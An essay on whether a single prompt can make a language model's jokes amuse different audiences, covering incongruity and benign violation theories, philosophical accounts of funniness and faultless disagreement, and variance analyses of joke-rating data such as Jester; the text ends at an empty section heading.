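# The subjectivity of humour and the limits of a single prompt for writing jokes across cultures

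## How jokes work and how a language model is made to write them

Humour is subjective, so whether a joke amuses depends on who hears it as well as on how good it is. *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (2023) divides the predictors of amusement into features of the joke, such as its content and structure, and characteristics of the audience. "Audience" here means anyone a joke is meant to amuse, from one listener to a whole country.

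The subjectivity of humour became a practical problem when people began asking language models for jokes. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The same assistant answers people of many countries, ages and beliefs, and its makers can steer it with a single set of written instructions. It is unclear whether such instructions could make it funny to all of those people, partly because there is no agreed correct answer about what is funny. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language tasks that depend on opinion and feeling, lists humour among those that often lack a single ground truth, which makes models harder to train and test.

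### Incongruity theory

Most philosophers and psychologists who study humour start from incongruity, the violation of what we normally expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, Aristotle told speakers that they could get a laugh by creating an expectation and then breaking it, and stand-up comedians now call those two parts the set-up and the punch line. In the 1970s the psychologists Thomas Shultz and Jerry Suls argued that the pleasure comes from resolving the incongruity, when the listener finds a way of reading the punch line that makes sense of it.

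A pun from Reddit shows the steps: "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose." The question leads a reader to expect a reason, but the answer seems broken because it puts a noun, the name of a sugar, where the sentence needs a verb. Said aloud, "lactose" also sounds like "lack toes", which loosely explains why something can't walk. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) needed unfunny versions of such jokes to train a humour detector, and had a language model rewrite this one. The new answer, "They lack appendages", keeps nearly all of the meaning but isn't funny, because the reader no longer has a mismatch to resolve.

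The computer scientist Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, tried to state the theory precisely enough to program. In the version he called surprise disambiguation, the set-up has two readings, one much more obvious than the other, and the punch line clashes with the obvious reading but fits the hidden one. His definition refers to what a reader is likely to notice, and readers differ. He reports a dispute over a riddle in which a cookie cries because its mother had been "a wafer" so long. Shultz thought people first take the word to mean a biscuit and then hear "away for", but two other researchers asked people informally and found that most heard "away for" first.

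So under incongruity theory, whether a joke works depends on what the audience expects and what they can recall to resolve the incongruity. A child who doesn't know the word "lactose" can't get the milk joke in any language. Ritchie's example from British football requires more of the listener: "Kevin Keegan isn't fit to lace George Best's drinks." The listener must have heard of Best's drinking, consider Keegan the lesser player, and recognise the stock insult about not being fit to lace another man's boots. The philosopher Ted Cohen called jokes with such requirements "conditional".

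Translating the milk joke into French loses the pun. French also calls the sugar *lactose*, but lacking toes is *manquer d'orteils*, which sounds nothing like it, so a translator can keep the reference to milk or the one to toes, but not both. *Pun Intended* (2026) notes that an equivalent pun rarely exists in the other language, so the translator often has to invent new wordplay.

*Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) gives figures for English and French. Native French translators judged 13,755 literal machine translations from 2023, and about 17% succeeded, meaning that they kept both the sense and some wordplay. Some literal versions work because the two languages share a few double meanings, such as seeing the sun "in a different light". The best system of 2025, which often departed from the literal wording, succeeded about 77% of the time. A human translator's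 version of one pun shows how changing the wording can preserve the joke. In English, a skier retires because he was "going downhill". In French, he retires because he could not manage to *remonter la pente*, which means to climb back up the slope and is also the idiom for recovering from hardship. The judges were checking for wordplay, however, and nobody measured whether French readers laughed. On these figures, a joke with fixed wording usually fails in translation, while a system that writes afresh for each language can do much better.

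### Benign violation theory

Plenty of broken expectations are not funny. The psychologists Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, found that writers use "incongruity" to mean at least four things (surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation) and argued that none of these definitions separates funny experiences from unfunny ones. Surprise is a particularly poor predictor of what is funny. Warren, Adam Barsky and Peter McGraw, in a summary of their research review for SPSP, cite controlled studies in which stand-up routines drew more laughter when the punch lines were easier to predict.

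Their alternative is benign violation theory, first set out in *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010). Under this theory, three conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient for humour: a person must see something as a violation (a threat to how the world ought to be), see it as benign (harmless or acceptable), and make both judgements at once. McGraw and Warren tested three things that can make a violation seem benign: another norm permits it, the person cares little about the norm it breaks, or the event feels remote.

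In one experiment, 73 people on a university campus read about a man who had his dead father's permission to do whatever he wished with the ashes. In one version he buries them, and in the other he snorts them. An observer who did not know which version each person had read saw 8% of the burial readers and 32% of the snorting readers smile or laugh. Across both versions, 44% of the people who could see the son's act as both wrong and not wrong smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

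The most relevant experiment for comparing audiences used a story about a church that raffled off a large SUV to its members. Among the 39 students who read it, 65% of churchgoers and 69% of non-churchgoers reported disgust, but 92% of the non-churchgoers reported amusement, compared with 62% of the churchgoers. Both groups seem to have recognised the violation but differed in how much the norm mattered to them. The percentages imply only 13 non-churchgoers and 26 churchgoers, so two or three different answers would have noticeably changed the gap in amusement. The experiment illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is too small to measure the size of the effect reliably.

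The theory has trouble explaining puns. Its defenders say a pun breaks one rule of language but is excused by another. In a joke about German sausages being "the wurst", for example, the spelling is wrong for "worst" but right for sausage. *Play-mirth theory* (Hatzithomas, 2024) reports the objection that people constantly break the rules of language and hardly anyone laughs. A defender can answer that an ordinary slip has no second rule to excuse it. That partly answers the objection, but many slips are plainly harmless anyway, and the theory's defenders still have to explain why most of them aren't funny.

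The theory still depends on the audience, because a violation is benign only if somebody sees it that way. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* (2024) acknowledges that the boundary is hard to fix. It also describes a trait called cavalier humour beliefs, the conviction that a joke is only a joke, and people high in this trait enjoy offensive jokes more. In Science 2.0's *Why Are Some Things Funny?*, McGraw applied the theory to whole countries. He said that comedies travel less well than action films because cultures differ in how a violation can be harmless, and that the comedies that do travel contain a lot of physical humour. This was a remark in a press release, unsupported by data on countries, but it follows from the theory.

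### From a prompt to a joke

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. It may be as short as "Tell me a funny joke" or run to pages of advice on style and taste. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. This process gives every possible answer *y* a probability given the prompt *x*, which researchers write as π(*y* | *x*). They call π a policy, the general term for a rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an output for each input.

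*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers from one model to that same short request, and they contain only five distinct jokes. Four answers are about a chicken at a séance, and three explain that scientists don't trust atoms because "they make up everything". The policy is random but gives most of the probability to a few stock jokes. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, trace the difficulty to training, in which a model learns to make likely text more likely, although a punch line should be unlikely. Old punch lines may be an exception because the training text repeats them so often, which would explain why the joke about atoms recurs.

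The easiest way to change a policy is to change the prompt. A persona prompt tells the model to write or judge as a described kind of person would. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that standard prompts led to jokes bunched around a few themes, such as skeletons and atoms, while prompts describing a varied cast of characters led to a wider spread of jokes.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes the numbers inside the model, so it behaves differently even when the prompt stays the same. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) turned theories of humour into six personas, such as a Cynic for superiority theory and a Wordsmith for puns. They had larger models write 24 jokes in these voices for each of 1,200 prompts, kept the ten best per prompt, and fine-tuned a small model on the resulting 12,000 jokes, raising the probability π(*y* | *x*)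 that it gave to each.

Such training may teach something narrower than humour in general. Turgeman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to tell jokes from non-jokes, a task on which guessing scores 50%. After training on one-liners, it scored 95% on new one-liners but 51% on Reddit's "dad jokes". When trained on the dad jokes instead, it did better on unfamiliar kinds of humour, scoring 68% to 71% on the other three. Recognising a joke is easier than writing one, so these results can't be applied directly to joke-writing, but they suggest that the choice of examples matters a good deal.

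Somebody has to decide which jokes are "best", and the usual raw material is the preference comparison, a judgement of which of two jokes is funnier. A reward model turns many such judgements into a score. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*, which training adjusts until the answers that judges preferred tend to get the higher numbers. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

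P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two jokes have equal scores, each is expected to win half the time, and if joke A leads by one point, it is expected to win about 73% of the time. Engineers can then use the score to pick the best of many candidate jokes, or to train the policy to write high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation, which Ajayi and Mitra also tried, omits the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the winning joke relative to the losing one.

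Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, built a system that combines most of these methods without fine-tuning the models that wrote the jokes. They prompted three commercial models to list associations with a topic and combine them into jokes, collected 50 candidates for each task, and removed near-duplicates. A language model then compared candidates in pairs on 17 features, such as having a clear punch line, and a small statistical model used those comparisons to predict which joke people would prefer. Tikhonov and Ivanov had collected 2,543 human comparisons to fit the statistical model, but left out those in which the judge called both jokes good or both bad. In a contest decided by human judges, the system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. It used the same 17 features for all three languages and wrote the jokes directly in each. The result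 is encouraging for the hope that one procedure can serve many audiences, though Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that any single preference model may overfit, that is, learn the quirks of the people who supplied its ratings.

Their warning applies to the formula above, where the score *r* depends on the prompt and the joke but not on the listener. If churchgoers and non-churchgoers both rate the raffle story, the model has to give it a single score unless someone adds information about who is asking.

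### The question and three ways to answer it

For a given language model and a stated set of audiences, is there one fixed prompt that makes the model's jokes amuse every audience about as much as they would if the model had information about that audience? Somebody has to choose how large a difference still counts as "about as much". Requiring the model to amuse everyone would be unreasonable, since no human comedian does, so the comparison is with the same model when it is better informed. The prompt has to work for every audience, not just on average, because a high average can hide a group that never laughs.

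The simplest candidate is a fixed prompt, which gives the model the same instructions for everybody and no information about who is listening. It costs almost nothing, and anyone can read and criticize it. It can draw on what the model has learned about jokes, and its writer can include instructions based on the theories, such as to build an expectation, hide a second reading and keep the violation harmless. But it can't supply the particular expectation or sense of harm, because those depend on the listener.

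A pooled preference model, which learns from many people's ratings to predict one shared ranking of jokes, might pick up tastes that no prompt-writer could put into words. But when two groups want opposite things, a single ranking must either compromise or favour the larger group. The remaining approach is to tune the system to a group or a person. Individual tuning can learn one person's taste directly from their own choices or ratings, provided that the taste is stable and the person rates enough jokes.

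The phrase "one prompt" is ambiguous. On a weak reading, one prompt can contain separate instructions for French teenagers, Texan churchgoers and many other audiences, and tell the model to find out which audience is present. This makes the claim that one prompt can serve everybody much easier to defend. On the strong reading, the model gets the same instructions every time and no information about the listener, so its jokes have to work for any listener.

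## Deciding whose amusement counts

Suppose most of a crowd laughs at a joke that every professional comedian in the room thinks is feeble. Whether the joke is funny depends on what "funny" means, and anyone building a system to write jokes has to choose a definition before they can judge its jokes. Philosophers have proposed four main accounts. A joke might be funny because good judges would enjoy it, because it tends to amuse some group of people, because it deserves amusement whether or not anyone laughs, or because it suits the speaker's own sense of humour.

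### Good judges, groups and merit

The first account comes from David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), which is about art and literature in general. Hume wanted a rule that could reconcile people's different tastes, or at least confirm one and condemn another. He didn't think beauty was in the object itself, but he compared taste to eyesight in a passage reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. We call the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. Similarly, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have delicacy of taste (noticing every ingredient of a work), practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. A true judge of comedy would presumably catch the second meaning of a pun and have heard enough jokes to recognise a stale one.

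Critics have long called Hume's reliance on good judges circular, since we may be able to recognise such judges only by their enjoyment of good work. Hume partly answers this with a story he took from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that the men have delicate palates without anyone having to decide whether the wine was good. We can check whether a listener noticed the pun in a joke, but that doesn't tell us whether noticing it should have made them laugh.

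Although Hume is the best-known defender of a standard of taste, he also thought that some differences of taste were nobody's fault, namely those that come from temperament and from the customs of one's age and country. For this reason, he expected comedy to be hard to enjoy in other countries or periods. French and English audiences did not enjoy certain plays by Terence and Machiavelli in which the heroine never appears on stage. Hume thought that a learned person could make allowances for the foreign custom but a common audience could not.

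On the dispositional account, a joke is funny if it would tend to amuse the members of some group, G, in some circumstances, C. A joke can therefore be funny before anyone has heard it, just as arsenic is poisonous even in a sealed bottle. Whether a joke counts as funny depends on how we fill in G and C. If G is all of humanity, hardly anything is funny. If G is a single nation or person, there is no single property of being funny, only many properties such as funny-to-Britons and funny-to-me. C has to rule out listeners who are exhausted or didn't hear the punch line, but it is harder to say whether it should also rule out those who have never heard of a politician the joke mentions.

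On the merit account, something is funny if it merits amusement, whether or not people laugh at it. In *Just Joking*, Gaut (1998) imagines that the ancient Romans found it wildly amusing to watch animals tear slaves apart, and says that this would not make it funny. He compares being funny with being boring. People who argue about whether a book is boring point to its ideas and style rather than surveying readers. Gaut still counts reactions as evidence if they come from observers who meet certain standards, which brings him close to Hume.

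Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, treat reasons for amusement as "non-compelling". A joke that merits amusement can give everyone a reason to be amused without putting anyone at fault for not laughing, much as a good film gives people a reason to see it but no obligation. They also think the social setting in which someone tells a joke can change those reasons. Their account makes merit much easier to reconcile with ordinary differences in taste, but gives less guidance about which of two good jokes to tell.

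### Relativism and faultless disagreement

The simplest form of the fourth account is contextualism, according to which "that's funny" means roughly "that suits my sense of humour". MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that people then couldn't disagree about whether a joke is funny. If Ann says "That joke was funny", Ben can reply "No, it wasn't". If she says "That joke was amusing to me", the same reply makes no sense, because she is talking only about her own reaction. A contextualist can say that "funny" refers to a sense of humour that the people in a conversation share, or are trying to establish. But an adult who overhears ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny may think they are wrong without being part of their conversation.

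Many people want to say that in such cases Ann and Ben really do disagree and neither is mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and there is a short argument that it is impossible. If the joke is funny, Ben has said something false, and if it isn't, Ann has, so one of them is mistaken. The philosopher Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject the idea as incoherent, with relativists as one of two exceptions.

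MacFarlane's relativism blocks the argument by making truth depend on who is assessing the claim. Ann is right and Ben is wrong when judged by Ann's sense of humour, and the reverse is true when judged by Ben's. They disagree because there is no point of view from which both are right. They are faultless only in the sense that each is right from their own point of view. MacFarlane also suggests why people have arguments that nobody can win. Controversy is uncomfortable, so it pushes people towards a shared sense of humour, and we want others to appreciate our jokes and to tell jokes that we appreciate.

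The philosopher Andy Egan reaches a similar result but starts from what goes on in a person's mind when they find something funny. He first considers disagreements of degree, such as whether a comedian is hilarious or just pretty funny, where it is especially plausible that nobody is wrong. He doesn't think all disagreements about comedy are like this, since everyone ought to agree that the stand-up Steven Wright is funnier than a friend who keeps getting Wright's jokes slightly wrong.

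Egan then asks whose disposition matters in the dispositional account. If a joke has to amuse everybody to be funny, no joke is funny. If it only has to amuse the speaker, Ann and Ben are each describing themselves, so again they don't disagree.

Egan's solution is to treat the belief that a joke is funny as a belief about oneself. Most beliefs are about what the world is like, but some are about the believer's own place in it. If a bear is chasing Ann while Ben watches, they may agree on every fact about the scene, yet only Ann should think "a bear is chasing me". Philosophers call such beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself", and treat them as ascribing a property to oneself. On Egan's account, someone who thinks a joke is funny ascribes to themselves a disposition to be amused by it in the right circumstances. If Ann has that disposition and Ben lacks it, her belief and his denial are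 both correct. Either could still be wrong about their own dispositions, for example by judging a film while half asleep.

That explains why neither is at fault, but Egan still has to show that they disagree. In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, Egan (2021) says that the two beliefs can be incompatible, meaning that no one person could correctly hold both. This would not be so if Ann's belief were about Ann and Ben's about Ben. But incompatibility isn't enough for disagreement, since two people in different cities can think "I am in New York" and "I am not in New York" without disagreeing. Egan therefore adds that saying "that's funny" in a conversation invites the listeners to accept the same belief about themselves, and Ben has to decline. The invitation is reasonable only if everyone takes the group to have similar senses of humour. For people who never speak to each other,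 Egan appeals to the dispute they would have if they did, though he admits that this needs adjusting, since whether two people would argue depends partly on how much they dislike conflict.

Egan's account allows for faultless disagreement, in which Ann and Ben disagree about what is funny but neither belief is false. When their senses of humour really differ, though, they are talking on a false assumption, so something has still gone wrong in the conversation. Some philosophers would rather deny that the two disagree. *There Are No Genuine Disagreements about Funniness* (2015) argues from the premise that something is funny only if someone experiences it as funny. Egan ends by wondering whether the feeling that some subjects are "less than fully objective" is a single phenomenon, and says this worries him because he has defended the same treatment for many different subjects.

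### Does disagreement show that there is no fact?

Disagreement about what is funny does not by itself show that there is no fact about it. Two research groups with different evidence can disagree about what caused an epidemic, even though the epidemic did have a cause.

A better argument needs at least two more premises. The first is that people would still disagree even if they all understood the joke, paid attention and were in a fit state to judge it. The second is that if there were a fact about whether the joke is funny, such people would tend to agree on it. Both premises are open to challenge. In *A Comedy of Errors*, Doerfler (2012) challenges the first by arguing that some things are funny whatever anyone's sense of humour, and that we should expect a great deal of disagreement anyway. Tiredness, drink and distraction can stop a person from being amused by something funny, or make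 them laugh at something that isn't.

Doerfler also explains why arguments about comedy so rarely persuade anyone. If a reliable friend tells you that the coffee shop opens at seven, you know when it opens. If the same friend tells you that a film is hilarious, you can say that it is supposed to be funny or probably is, but it would be odd to say "it's hilarious" without having seen it. You are entitled to that judgement only if the film has amused you. So a person can have excellent reasons for thinking a film funny and still be unable to pass that conclusion on to anyone else, which would make a dispute about it look hopeless even if one side were right.

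MacFarlane's case against a plain fact about what is funny rests on how we respond to disagreement, as well as on the disagreement itself. If there were such a fact, he says, most of us would be "humor-blind", as some people are colour-blind. But colour-blind people learn to be cautious about red and green, while we go on calling things funny even though we know that many others disagree. Doerfler's example points the other way. David finds a film merely silly, but begins to doubt his verdict when his friend Bob, whose judgement he respects, tells him that it has a subversive thread. This seems true to how people behave, but David may have missed something in the film. Doerfler's view is harder to defend when both people have noticed everything and still differ.

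The story of the raffled SUV, which amused fewer churchgoers than non-churchgoers, may be such a case. Someone who believes in a single standard can reply that piety prejudiced the churchgoers, or that indifference made the others too easily pleased. But they then need a reason for choosing one reply over the other that doesn't assume the story is funny or that it isn't, and counting laughs can't provide that reason.

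If nobody can find such a reason, then some comparisons have no answer that holds for everybody. It doesn't follow that all opinions about comedy are equally good, since people with very different tastes may all prefer the well-told version of a joke to the botched one. But agreement doesn't prove a judgement right, because on Gaut's account everyone in an amphitheatre can be wrong.

### Can a joke be wrong to tell and still funny?

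In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named a mistake they thought was common in writing about the emotions, the "moralistic fallacy". They distinguished whether an emotion is morally right to feel from whether it is fitting, meaning that it represents its object accurately. Envy is fitting if a rival really does have something good that you lack, though it may still be wrong to feel it. Yao describes the fallacy as inferring that an emotion is inaccurate directly from the claim that it is morally inappropriate. Applied to humour, the fallacy is to argue that a joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to laugh at it. But whispering a joke at a funeral may be wrong precisely because the joke is very funny.

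Gaut's essay, published two years earlier, defends a view that this criticism threatens. According to this view, which he calls ethicism, using a joke's content to express a bad attitude counts against its funniness. The joke may still be funny overall, for example because of a clever pun. Gaut rejects both the view that vicious jokes are never funny and the view that viciousness can make a joke funnier. His claim is about particular tellings, because the same joke about the Irish can express contempt when a bigot tells it and affection when a friend does.

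Gaut avoids the crudest form of the mistake. He points out that it may be wrong to laugh at a clumsy man with a fragile ego and still proper to be amused by him. His argument concerns whether a joke fits its target. The British politician Denis Healey said that being attacked by Geoffrey Howe was "like being savaged by a dead sheep". Gaut thinks the line worked because Howe's attack was feeble and Howe was tough enough to take the reply. If the line had deeply wounded Howe, it would have been unjust and its humour flawed at best.

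One can easily resist that last step by saying that the line would have been just as funny and a good deal crueller. The philosopher Noël Carroll makes an objection of this kind. According to Roberts (2023) in *Humour is a funny thing*, Carroll says that Gaut's argument conflates comic merit with moral merit. A joke might not morally deserve our amusement and yet have everything it needs to be funny.

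*Beyond a Joke* defends Gaut by arguing that nobody can be amused by something unless they appraise it as benign, which is also one of the conditions in benign violation theory. Immorality could therefore make a joke less funny, because a listener who sees real malice in it may be unable to see it as harmless. But a bigot may find the same joke benign and laugh at it, so the argument shows at most that immorality makes a joke less funny to people who mind. Gaut's conclusion also requires that the bigot's amusement be a comic mistake as well as a moral one, which is the point in dispute. Ethicism could still be true, but it needs support from something other than the wrongness of laughing.

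### What each account tells a builder to optimise

A builder who follows Hume should recruit expert judges with wide experience of comedy, check that they understand the references, and train the system towards their joint verdict. Given what Hume said about foreign plays, the builder might need a different panel for each country, or judges who are unusually good at making allowances.

Under the dispositional account, a builder should maximise amusement in a chosen group. The usual shortcut is to go with the majority, but this can leave a minority unamused. Suppose a system has 100 listeners, 60 in one group and 40 in another. Joke A amuses 50 people in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Joke B amuses 24 in each. If everyone must hear the same joke, A gets 50 laughs to B's 48, but none come from the smaller group. If the system can tell the groups apart, it can give A to the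 larger group and B to the smaller one and get 74 laughs.

Contextualism and both forms of relativism suggest that each listener's own amusement is what counts. A reward model's score *r* would then depend on the listener as well as on the prompt and the joke. The builder still has to choose which circumstances count, because a person may enjoy different jokes late at night on a phone than when rested and paying attention. If MacFarlane is right that people argue about jokes partly to bring their tastes together, those tastes may also change as listeners talk to one another.

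Merit is the hardest target to measure, because counting laughs can't show whether a joke deserves them. A builder would have to list what makes a joke deserve amusement, such as originality or a well-aimed punch line, and defend that list by argument. They should also score funniness separately from whether a joke is acceptable to tell, as D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction suggests, so that a system can refuse to tell an offensive joke without rating it as unfunny.

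A builder can still learn about this from ratings, despite Doerfler's point about testimony. Ratings are only other people's reports, but he allows that such reports can support the judgement that something is probably funny, which is enough for choosing between two jokes.

The choice of target also affects how much a single prompt can achieve. If the target is merit, or the verdict of one panel of experts, it is the same for every audience, and a fixed prompt could in principle meet it even if some audiences did not laugh. A builder who wants those audiences to laugh has to count their amusement separately.

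## Measuring how far people and countries disagree

Counting audiences separately is only worthwhile if they differ by more than a little. Researchers can use a table of ratings, with a row for each person and a column for each joke, to measure how much they differ. But the table mixes four sources of variation: some jokes are more popular than others, some people rate more generously, particular people like particular jokes, and people don't always give the same joke the same rating twice.

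### The parts of a rating

The standard method for separating the four is called variance decomposition, and it assumes that they add up. If person *i* rates joke *j* on occasion *t*, the method treats the rating as a sum:

rating = *m* + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *c*(*i*, *j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*, *t*)

Here *m* is the average of all the ratings, *a*(*i*) is how far this person's ratings usually fall above or below *m*, and *b*(*j*) is the same measure for this joke's ratings. The person-by-joke interaction, *c*(*i*, *j*), is the part of the rating that depends on how well this joke suits this person. Finally, *e* is noise that would differ if the person rated the joke again, such as the effect of a slip of the finger or a passing mood. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are independent, their variances add up to the variance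 of the ratings, so each accounts for a share of the total.

In the smallest useful example, Ann rates joke A 8 and joke B 2, while Ben rates joke A 2 and joke B 8. Each joke and each person averages 5, so *a* and *b* are zero and, ignoring noise for now, all of the variance comes from the interaction. Someone who looked only at the averages would call the jokes equally good. Telling both people the same joke gets an average rating of 5, while telling Ann joke A and Ben joke B gets an 8 from each.

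The table below compares this case with two others that have the same overall average and the same variance.

| Ann's ratings of A and B | Ben's ratings of A and B | Source of the variance | Average if both hear the same joke | Average if each hears their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | Popularity of the jokes | 8 (joke A) | 8 |
| 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 | Generosity of the people | 5 (either joke) | 5 |
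| 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | Match between person and joke | 5 (either joke) | 8 |

Information about the listener improves the choice of joke only when there is some interaction between listener and joke. If Ann is simply more generous than Ben and rates every joke higher by the same amount, the same joke is still best for both, so knowing this doesn't help a comedian choose one. Ann may not even be more amused than Ben, since some people just use higher numbers. To find out how much a fixed prompt loses, we should therefore compare the size of the interaction with the differences in the jokes' overall popularity, and leave out differences in generosity.

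### Why people have to rate the same joke twice

Suppose Ann rates joke A 8 and joke B 2, Ben rates them 2 and 8, and both rate the jokes again a week later. If their ratings stay the same, their tastes really do differ. If they swap ratings, each person's average for each joke over the two weeks is 5, so the pattern in the first week was noise. In that case, anyone who told Ann joke A in the second week because of her earlier 8 would have got a 2.

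With one rating for each person and joke, we can estimate only the sum of the noise and the interaction between person and joke, which statisticians call the residual. Having the same people rate the same jokes again can separate the two. If a person's taste hasn't changed and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the first and second ratings equals the share of the variance that isn't noise.

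When people rate the same thing twice, they may remember their first rating, which makes their taste look steadier than it is. They may also be in a different mood, and a real change in what amuses them then counts as noise. Without repeat ratings, though, it is hard to tell how much of the residual is personal taste. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed public ratings of faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells. For smells, the residual made up 68% of the variance, but when 55 people smelled some of the substances again, their residuals correlated at only 0.31, so less than a third of the residual variance was repeatable. A model that learned from each person's earlier ratings predicted the rest no better than the average of everyone else's ratings did.

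### How much is the joke, and how much the listener?

The main study of this kind for humour is *The relative importance of joke and audience characteristics in eliciting amusement*, by Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg (2022). They ran five preregistered studies, recording their plans in advance, with samples from 118 to 54,905 people. The raters were website visitors, students and paid online workers. The interaction between person and joke explained the most variance in funniness ratings, followed by differences between people and then differences between jokes.

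*Why do people laugh?*, Rosenbusch's summary of the project, reports that if one person gave a joke a 10, there was an 11% chance that another randomly chosen person also gave it a 10. There was a 41% chance that the first person gave a 10 to a different, randomly chosen joke. The results varied noticeably between funny words, written jokes, memes and videos, but the audience always mattered more than the joke. However, some of that 41% must come from people who give 10s to many jokes, and their high ratings don't help anyone choose a joke for them.

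Exact shares are available from Jester, a public collection of ratings of 150 jokes on a scale from −10 to +10. Its 54,905 raters match the number in the largest sample of Rosenbusch and colleagues, so it is almost certainly the same data. Higashi analysed the 11,067 people who had rated at least 50 of the jokes. The jokes' average ratings accounted for 8% of the variance and the residual for 60%, which leaves about 32% for differences between people's averages. Rosenbusch and colleagues found the same order. But Jester holds only one rating for each person and joke, so decomposing the variance can't separate the interaction between person and joke from the noise. The 60% is therefore an upper limit on the interaction, which could be far smaller.

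Two rough calculations suggest how much lower. The first uses a measure of noise from Rosenbusch and Visser's *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*. They asked 407 people to rate ten jokes and memes a second time, and 90% of these people did so four to seven days after the first. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49, so about half of the variance was noise or change of mood. If people who used Jester were equally inconsistent, noise would account for 51 of the 60 percentage points, leaving 9 for the interaction. The jokes, people and rating scale differed from Jester's, so this shows only that the interaction could be quite small.

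The second calculation uses Jester alone. Higashi found that a person's other ratings help to predict which jokes they will like, beyond what the jokes' popularity predicts, so the residual isn't pure noise. With differences in generosity removed, a joke's popularity correlated with an individual's ratings at 0.34. A method that also used 100 of the person's own ratings raised the correlation by about 0.13. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so the explained share of the variance within a person's ratings rose from about 12% to 22%. That variance is 68% of the total, so the interaction this method detected accounts for about 7% of all the variance in Jester. More ratings or a better method might detect more.

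If these figures are roughly right, the repeatable part of the interaction is about as large as the popularity of the jokes, which was 8%, and not seven or eight times as large, as the raw residual would suggest. So a builder who tells everyone the most popular jokes would miss about half of what a well-informed choice of joke could achieve. *Why do people laugh?* advises studying the audience instead of searching for the best possible joke, but these figures suggest that a builder should do both. Rosenbusch and Visser later softened the advice in the same way, recommending that practitioners concentrate on the audience's past ratings without discarding the joke's average.

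Rosenbusch and Visser also tested which facts about people predict their amusement. In their first study, 5,473 people in Germany, the UK and the US each rated ten jokes and memes. A program given only other people's ratings of a joke and this person's ratings of other jokes explained 33% of the variance in ratings it hadn't been given. Adding age, gender, personality, mood and attitudes raised this to 36%. Most of those facts describe a person in general, so they don't help much in predicting how well a particular joke will suit that person.

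Their second study, with 5,502 other people and ten new jokes and memes, measured the match more directly by asking everyone whether they understood each joke and whether it seemed friendly or aggressive. The two averages alone now explained 18% of the variance, and adding these answers and the facts about the person raised the figure to 34%. Knowing how a person sees a particular joke therefore helps, as benign violation theory predicts. But people can answer these questions only after hearing the joke, so a system choosing what to tell them would have to guess the answers. Calling a joke friendly may also be partly a way of saying that they enjoyed it.

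Rosenbusch and Visser say these predictions have passed the limit set by noise, which seems too strong. With a retest correlation of 0.49, a program with complete information about the stable effects of the person, the joke and the match between them would explain 49% of the variance. These predictions explain 34%, so there is some room for improvement.

### Different emphasis or opposite taste

A fixed prompt can still work even when the interaction is large. Suppose Ann and Ben both like wordplay and absurdity, but Ann cares much more about wordplay and Ben much more about absurdity. They will rank many jokes differently, but an absurd pun could please both of them. But if Ann enjoys dark jokes and Ben dislikes them, making a joke darker improves it for her and makes it worse for him, so no single joke can give both of them what they want.

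Higashi tried to distinguish these two situations. The method places every joke on several shared dimensions, which a program learns from the ratings, and gives every person a weight on each dimension. In one version of the model, people can differ only in how heavily they weigh a dimension. In a more flexible version, a person's weight can also have the opposite sign from most people's. If the flexible version predicts ratings much better, some people must want the reverse of what the majority wants.

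Allowing for opposite tastes improved predictions for artworks, where most people preferred figurative paintings but 28% had the opposite preference. For jokes, a model that let people put different emphasis on the same qualities raised the correlation between its predictions and a person's ratings from 0.34 to 0.38 when given 20 of their ratings, and to 0.40 when given 50. Also allowing for opposite tastes added only about 0.004 to either figure. This is the most hopeful result in the literature for someone who wants one prompt to serve everybody, because it suggests that people who disagree about jokes mostly want the same things in different proportions.

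The evidence for it is thin. Each person had rated too few jokes for the method to estimate their weights reliably. When Higashi split a person's ratings in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates had a reliability of only 0.26. The models also used just a few dimensions and missed much of the individual taste that the less restrictive method had found in the same ratings. There was some sign that people can have opposite tastes. For the quarter of people whose weights looked most reversed, assuming that they differed only in emphasis lowered prediction accuracy by 0.065, more than the whole model had gained for the average person. Higashi concludes that people with opposite tastes exist but can be identified only weakly from the data.

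### Agreeing that something is a joke

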